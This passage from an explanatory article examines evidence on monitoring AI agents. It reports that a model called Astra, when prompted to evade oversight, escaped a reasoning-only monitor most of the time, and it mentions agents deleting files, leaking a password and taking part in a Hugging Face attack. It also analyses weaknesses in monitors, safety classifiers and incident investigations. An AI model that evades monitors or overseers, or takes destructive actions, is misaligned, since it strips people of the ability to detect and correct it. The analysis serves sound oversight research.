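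OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a system card passage reporting a decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations too. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of misbehaviour, according to Forkast. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring of reasoning has "no good substitute now", The Stack reports. According to Fortune, several outside experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its architecture, which other companies may extend until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

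OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The flag count alone can't establish that Astra behaves better, because flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 45%. OpenAI has other evidence, including tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries. It updated the system card on 9 September to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

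### Errors missing from the records

A company can count a monitor's misses only if something else reveals them. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents caught every case that employees had reported independently, along with others they hadn't noticed. That is encouraging, but the comparison would not include cases that both the employees and the monitor overlooked. The Hugging Face attack became known only through an alert from a different system and another company's disclosure.

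Counts of blocked actions are also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents one customer's record, in which about 10% of sessions included a refusal, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of including at least one refusal, so the customer's figure could occur even if every refusal were a mistake.

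Most of these figures also come from companies describing their own products. The METR and Redwood investigation is an exception, but it was limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that those investigations could take weeks or months.

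A person could also judge most of the actions in these records, such as deleting files, leaking a password or running an unfamiliar program. Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, more likely from inattention than from lack of knowledge. The activity in the Hugging Face attack came closer to being impossible for people to check, mainly because there was so much of it. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to review and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
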